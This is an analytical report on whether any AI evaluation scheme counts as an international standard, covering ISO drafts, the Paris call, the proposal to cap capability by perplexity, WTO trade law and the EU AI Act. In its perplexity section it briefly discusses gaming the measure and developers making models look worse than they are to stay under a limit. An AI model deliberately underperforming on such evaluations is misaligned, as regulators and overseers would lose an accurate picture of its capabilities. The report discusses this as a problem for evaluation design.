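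The American scheme was further along by August but harder to examine. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models. According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework.

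An outsider in August therefore could not complete even the first check, which is to identify the document. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train on published test items and details of a cybersecurity test could help an attacker. Neither reason justifies withholding the start date or a general description of what the metrics measure. Participating companies may know much more than the public, in which case they could follow the framework faithfully without anyone else being able to confirm it.

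Publishing the framework would let others inspect it, but it would still be one government's document, not an international standard. The same will be true of the Chinese benchmark if the centre completes it. Either could become the basis of an international standard if another country freely chose it or an open standards body took it up. The two countries with most of the leading developers are now building separate tests, which works against coherence.

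### The Paris call

The "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026 is a political declaration. BetaKit reports that six governments and ten AI companies signed it. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic and OpenAI of the United States, Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

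The companies promised to permit some independent testing of their models, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Signatories also agreed to disclose what their most capable models can do and what risks they pose, and to develop and follow common technical standards. The promise to develop standards shows that nobody had yet written or chosen the Paris call's technical standards, so nobody could adopt them yet.

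The call remains open to new signatories, which is a point in its favour. But a country that signs now accepts a text that others wrote, so it matters more whether the group that produces the technical standards is open. If the signatories use ISO's committee, outsiders will be able to take part through their national standards bodies. If they appoint their own working group, its rules on joining will need the same examination as the dolphin agreement's.

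Of the signatory governments, only Canada and France are also members of the Network, although Finland and the Netherlands are in it indirectly, through the European Union. Two groups with such different members could easily settle on different protocols. The signatories could reduce that risk by starting from the Network's guidance for capability tests, but the guidance leaves out safety tests, so they would need something else for those.

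The call has some American support because Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, although the US government did not. Ten companies is a substantial number, but they don't cover the industry without Google or any commitment from the Chinese government. BetaKit says it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

In September, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a political declaration calling for binding international oversight of the most advanced models, The Straits Times reported. The declaration is more demanding than the Paris call and more governments support it, but it isn't a test either.

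### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability limits

The newest candidate is a numerical measure that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November 2026. They proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

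Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As BIS, India's national standards body, explains, a lower score means better predictions. A model reads a passage in pieces called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

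A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random from four options each time. If the probability is always one in two, the perplexity is 2.

Perplexity is a scoring rule, and two developers who use it still need to agree on the text and the protocol. Suppose model A divides a passage into 100 tokens and gives each correct one a probability of one in four. Model B divides the same passage into 200 smaller tokens and gives each correct one a probability of one in two. Both give the whole passage the same probability, since $(1/4)^{100} = (1/2)^{200}$, so they predict it equally well. But A's perplexity is 4 and B's is 2. Developers can solve this by agreeing to average over words or characters instead of tokens. They must also choose a text that none of the models saw in training and decide how much of the preceding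 text each model may read.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Relying on it, he said, would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.

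The last objection is plausible if reinforcement learning improves a model's ability to carry out tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A developer close to the limit could then keep making its model more capable without changing the official number. A limit on capability might also give developers an incentive to cheat by making their models look worse at prediction than they are, whereas on most benchmarks they want to look good.

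Even a version that developers could not game would not be a safety benchmark, because two models with the same perplexity can differ completely in whether they help a user commit a crime. In OpenAI's proposal, the measure would determine when a developer had to demonstrate its safeguards, and a separate test would be needed to check whether those safeguards worked.

A measure can pass quickly from one developer to another, as perplexity did. Anthropic published its figures four days after OpenAI's proposal, whereas ISO's project was still a working draft a year after the vote to start it. Anthropic's figures count as adoption of the measure but not of a limit, because the companies have not agreed on one, and Kaplan's criticisms make it hard to read the figures as an endorsement. Both companies are American, so even this limited adoption is not international.

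### Verdicts

| Candidate | Latest status | Could every country take part? | Adoption by others | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Working draft of a Technical Specification, July 2026 | Yes, through national standards bodies; membership of the working group needs checking | None possible before publication | Not yet a standard, but the only candidate on a course to approval by ISO and IEC |
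| The Network's guidance | Complete and public, July 2026 | Not shown; ten members and no published procedure for joining | None known outside the members | A recommendation on running capability tests |
| AILuminate | Benchmark maintained by MLCommons | Outsiders may contribute; the terms of membership and voting need checking | Not known | A consortium's benchmark, without international approval |
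| China's safety benchmark | Work began in July 2026 | No; a national project with a very short call for participants | None known | A national benchmark in preparation |
| White House framework | Final but undisclosed, August 2026 | No | Not known | Impossible for outsiders to assess without the document |
| Paris call | Open for signature, November 2026 | Others may still sign; access to the future work on standards is unknown | Six governments and ten companies have signed, but there is no technical standard to adopt | A promise to develop standards |
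| Perplexity as a yardstick | Proposed on 30 November 2026 | No standards body is involved | Anthropic has published its figures | A measure of capability that two American developers are discussing |

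## What partial adoption allows one to claim, and what follows from it

Many documents and tests have some users or official support but are not international standards. A writer can still describe them accurately, and five descriptions cover most cases.

| Description | Least evidence needed | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| International standard | The published text, and a record of its approval by a recognised standardizing body that is open to every WTO member | Whether anyone uses it |
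| Draft international standard | A text that such a body has sent to its members for a vote | Whether the members will approve it, and in what form |
| Guidance agreed by a group of governments | The published text, the names of the governments and their statement that they agreed to it | Whether other governments could take part, and whether evaluators follow it |
| Benchmark used in several countries | Published results from users in at least three countries, not counting the maker, with the version each ran | Whether the users ran it the same way |
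| Benchmark used by some developers | Published results from at least two developers other than the maker | Whether it has users abroad |

"Several" has no fixed meaning, so the minimum of three countries is a choice. With only two, a writer can simply name them.

The word "draft" needs care because ISO uses "Draft International Standard" for the stage at which national bodies vote on a text. A working draft has not reached that stage, and ISO/IEC 42119-8 will skip it if the committee keeps to its plan for a Technical Specification.

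The five descriptions are not successive stages, because gaining users does not bring a benchmark any closer to approval. Two descriptions can be true of the same document, and a writer can then give both.

Four American developers and one European developer use the university group's 500-request test, so it is a benchmark used by some developers. To justify "used in several countries", it would need a user in another country, such as South Korea, rather than ten more in the United States. Instead of "an international standard for AI safety", the journalist could write "a safety test that five AI developers use", which is hardly longer and which a reader could check against five system cards.

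### Is an online model a product?

The legal consequences of the top description depend partly on what a country is regulating. The TBT Agreement covers goods and the way producers make them, but not services. A robot vacuum cleaner with a built-in language model is a good. A chatbot that runs on a server in California and answers a customer in Chile looks more like a service. The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS, 1995) defines trade in services to include supply "from the territory of one Member into the territory of any other Member". A model that a company downloads and runs on its own computers is harder to classify, because the company acquires something it can keep, as with a good, but nothing physical crosses the border.

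WTO members have not settled the question. The WTO's work programme on electronic commerce was meant to settle it for digital products, but members were still negotiating after 25 years, according to IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence*. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that a general "goods" label for generative AI is untenable and analyses national AI rules mainly under GATS.

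Governments already bring AI rules to the TBT Committee. The EU notified the committee of its draft AI Act in 2021 (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024, *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*). China then asked the EU to narrow its definition of an AI system and to drop a requirement that would give authorities access to source code. The EU replied that it had based the definition on the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

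These notifications are weak evidence that AI models are goods. Some governments file AI measures under a code for information technology, while Kenya filed its code of practice for AI under the customs heading for electrical machinery. Da Fonseca Azevedo infers that these governments are not assessing whether AI is a good or a service, and notes that nobody criticises a government for notifying too much.

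Even if a model counts as a good, a rule about it is a technical regulation only if the rule lays down product characteristics. Da Fonseca Azevedo thinks it is debatable whether privacy or human rights requirements do this. A maximum rate of harmful answers seems more likely to qualify, since it resembles a limit on lead in a toy's paint. But until a panel rules on this, nobody can safely claim that the TBT Agreement requires governments to base their rules for online chatbots on an ISO standard.

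### Standards under the services agreement

If an online model is a service, the relevant provision is Article VI:5 of GATS, which gives standards a much smaller role. It applies only in sectors where a country has made specific commitments to foreign suppliers, and only until WTO members agree on fuller rules for those sectors. In the meantime, a country may not apply licensing requirements, qualification requirements or technical standards that "nullify or impair" its commitments in a way that meets two conditions:

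- the requirements are not based on objective and transparent criteria, are more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service or, in the case of licensing procedures, are themselves a restriction on supply;
- other countries could not reasonably have expected them when the country made its commitments.

Under Article VI:5(b), any judgement of whether a country has complied must also take account of the "international standards of relevant international organizations" that the country applies. A footnote limits these organisations to bodies that meet the TBT Agreement's openness test.

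Suppose a country promised in 1995 to let foreign companies supply data-processing services. It now requires every online chatbot to take the 500-request test at a national laboratory, and another government complains. The complaining government could probably show that nobody expected such a test in 1995, although the defending country might reply that some safety rule was foreseeable. The main question would then be whether the requirement was objective and no more burdensome than necessary. An ISO standard that the country applied would support its defence, but the 500-request test would not, because no open international body has approved the test.

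Ignoring an ISO standard on the same subject would not by itself have put the country in breach of Article VI:5, but ignoring a relevant standard can breach Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement. Whether a chatbot is a good or a service can therefore determine whether an international standard restricts a regulator or is only available to help it.

Guidance from a group of governments may not count as an international standard under GATS either. The World Economic Forum's *How to make domestic trade regulation more uniform* (2015) warned that a strict reading of "standard" could leave out principles and guidelines. The ten-member international Network's guidance on automated evaluation would face that objection, and the Network has not shown that every WTO member can join. The Forum thought WTO members could clarify which standards count when they negotiate the fuller rules, without changing the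 treaty.

### Harmonised standards and the AI Act

The European Union gives some standards a stronger effect, whether they are international or written entirely in Europe. Under the AI Act, a harmonised standard is one that European standards organisations have approved at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). An ISO standard has this effect only if the European organisations adopt it and the Commission publishes the reference.

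EU product laws also sometimes let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside assessor, if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own "common specifications", that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July, keeps this condition. A manufacturer that followed a popular benchmark instead would still need an outside assessor.

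Different rules apply to developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red teaming. The article does not name a benchmark, and the July amendments left it unchanged.

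Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to running evaluations at least as good as the state of the art. The evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) call a result internally valid if it is true in the test setting and not a product of faulty methods, and externally valid if it is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere. They call it reproducible if others get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

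Under the code, developers should also make a serious effort to bring out what a model can do and, in most cases, involve independent outside evaluators. The code does not require any particular benchmark. A developer could include StrongREJECT or the 500-request test in its evidence, but would have to explain why the test suited the risk in question.

Signing the code has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard. According to the July amendments, codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not give a presumption of conformity, though developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. But Paskov and colleagues point out that a bad evaluation result could lead the EU's AI Office to request safety measures or have a model taken off the market. A benchmark can therefore affect a developer's legal position in Europe even if it is not a standard.

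### When scores from two countries can be compared

Suppose a French laboratory tests one model on the 500 requests and records 10 failures (2 per cent), while a South Korean laboratory tests another and records 20 (4 per cent). A reader needs to know that both laboratories used the same version of the requests, the same scoring rule and the same protocol before concluding that the first model is safer. If the South Korean laboratory translated the requests into Korean, it used a different version, and some requests may have become easier or harder to refuse.

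Even with identical methods, a difference between two scores could be due to chance. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. A model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

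For the two laboratories, treating the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{500} + \frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{500}} \approx 0.011$$

The measured difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from just below zero to about 4. Although one model failed twice as often as the other, the result is still barely compatible with no difference between them. If the laboratories published the result for each request, readers could see on which requests only one of the models failed and estimate the difference more precisely.

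Canada also advises evaluators who used another AI model to judge the answers to disclose its version, the instructions they gave it and how far people checked its verdicts. A judge that counts polite evasions as help would overstate the failures of a model that often evades, and testing more requests would not reduce this error.

Two laboratories can get closely matching results from a test that predicts little about what customers will experience. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance.

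### What a regulator needs before accepting another's results

Even if scores are comparable, a regulator must establish that the model tested abroad is the same version, with the same safeguards, as the one sold at home before relying on a foreign test. A developer may turn on an extra filter in only one country, and the foreign result would then apply to a different system.

The test conditions must also match the risk that worries the regulator. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, a Meta model that anyone can download. Meta tested how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content, but users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. The test was therefore a poor guide to the danger from people willing to do so. A regulator concerned only about ordinary users might still find it useful.

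A regulator also has to decide whether to trust the evaluator. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer. The regulator would want some way to check the work too, for instance by rerunning a sample of the test. Paskov and colleagues use "portability" to mean that different institutions can easily run the same evaluation, and they mention Inspect, software from the British government's AI institute, as a starting point.

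Some tests, such as questions about making weapons, are too dangerous to publish. The Canadian department suggests giving the public a general description and sharing more sensitive details with vetted recipients such as governments. A foreign regulator might then be able to check a result that a journalist could not. If the evaluator cannot share those details even with vetted recipients, it can still explain how it created and validated the questions.

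A regulator can accept a foreign laboratory's score without accepting the foreign pass mark. Suppose the French regulator allows failure rates of up to 3 per cent and the South Korean one up to 1 per cent. The South Korean regulator could accept the French laboratory's figure of 2 per cent as accurate and still reject the model. This is probably the easiest form of cooperation to agree on, because neither government has to change how much risk it tolerates.

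If a country licenses companies that offer AI services, Article VII of GATS lets it recognise licences or certificates from another country, by agreement or on its own initiative. It must then give other WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar arrangement or to show that their certificates also deserve recognition, and it may not use recognition to discriminate between countries. The article says that recognition should be based on multilaterally agreed criteria "wherever appropriate". An international standard for evaluation methods would supply such criteria, but two regulators that trust each other's laboratories can begin recognising each other's certificates without one.

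### The objection that standards are too slow

Critics of formal standardisation can point to FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. That rise took 14 months, while ISO and IEC allow a project 36 months to reach the approval stage. A committee that started work on Tier 4 at its launch might have approved it long after it stopped distinguishing between the best models.

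The EU's experience supports the critics too. Its July 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk AI partly because standards were late. Rules for uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

Tier 4, however, tests capability, and a safety test need not become obsolete in the same way. A saturated mathematics test can no longer rank the leading models, but a safety test on which every model refuses nearly all harmful requests can still serve as a minimum check, much as a brake test remains useful when almost every new car passes. The safety test loses its value if models have memorised the requests or criminals have moved on to other methods.

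The usual reply to the critics is to standardise the method and let the test items change. A standard could define what counts as a harmful answer, how evaluators should choose requests, how many attempts a model gets, how to score the answers and how to report uncertainty. A separate group could then write new requests every six months. Language examinations are similar in that candidates answer new questions at each sitting, but the rules for writing and marking them change much less often.

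Changing the items makes it harder to compare scores over time, so the group needs to link the editions, which it could do by running one unchanged reference model on both. If that model fails on 4 per cent of the old requests and 8 per cent of the new ones, the new edition is probably harder. A later model that fails on 6 per cent of the new requests then looks safer than the reference model, even though its failure rate is higher than the reference model's 4 per cent on the old edition. The reference model has to remain available, so a downloadable model is a better choice than one that its developer may retire.

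New items also need protection. The Canadian department recommends withholding some of them, and warns that developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data. It concludes that only withholding a large proportion would substantially reduce the problem. But the more items the group keeps secret, the more everyone else has to trust its choices.

Evaluation methods also go out of date. A standard for testing chatbots through text prompts would not cover how to test an agent that can send emails and spend money. Paskov and colleagues argue that rigid standards could even be harmful in such a fast-changing field, because evaluators might keep following an outdated method. They propose a taskforce of independent researchers, housed within the EU's AI institutions, to keep evaluation standards up to date.

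Such a taskforce could probably work faster than ISO, but it would be a European body, and a laboratory in Brazil or India might have no say in its revisions. An open international committee could reduce that problem by approving the general method and setting rules for who may revise the details, but its approval would not cover the items. If Brazil and India each wrote their own requests under the same ISO method, both could truthfully say they followed an international standard, but their scores would not be comparable until someone ran the same models on both sets.
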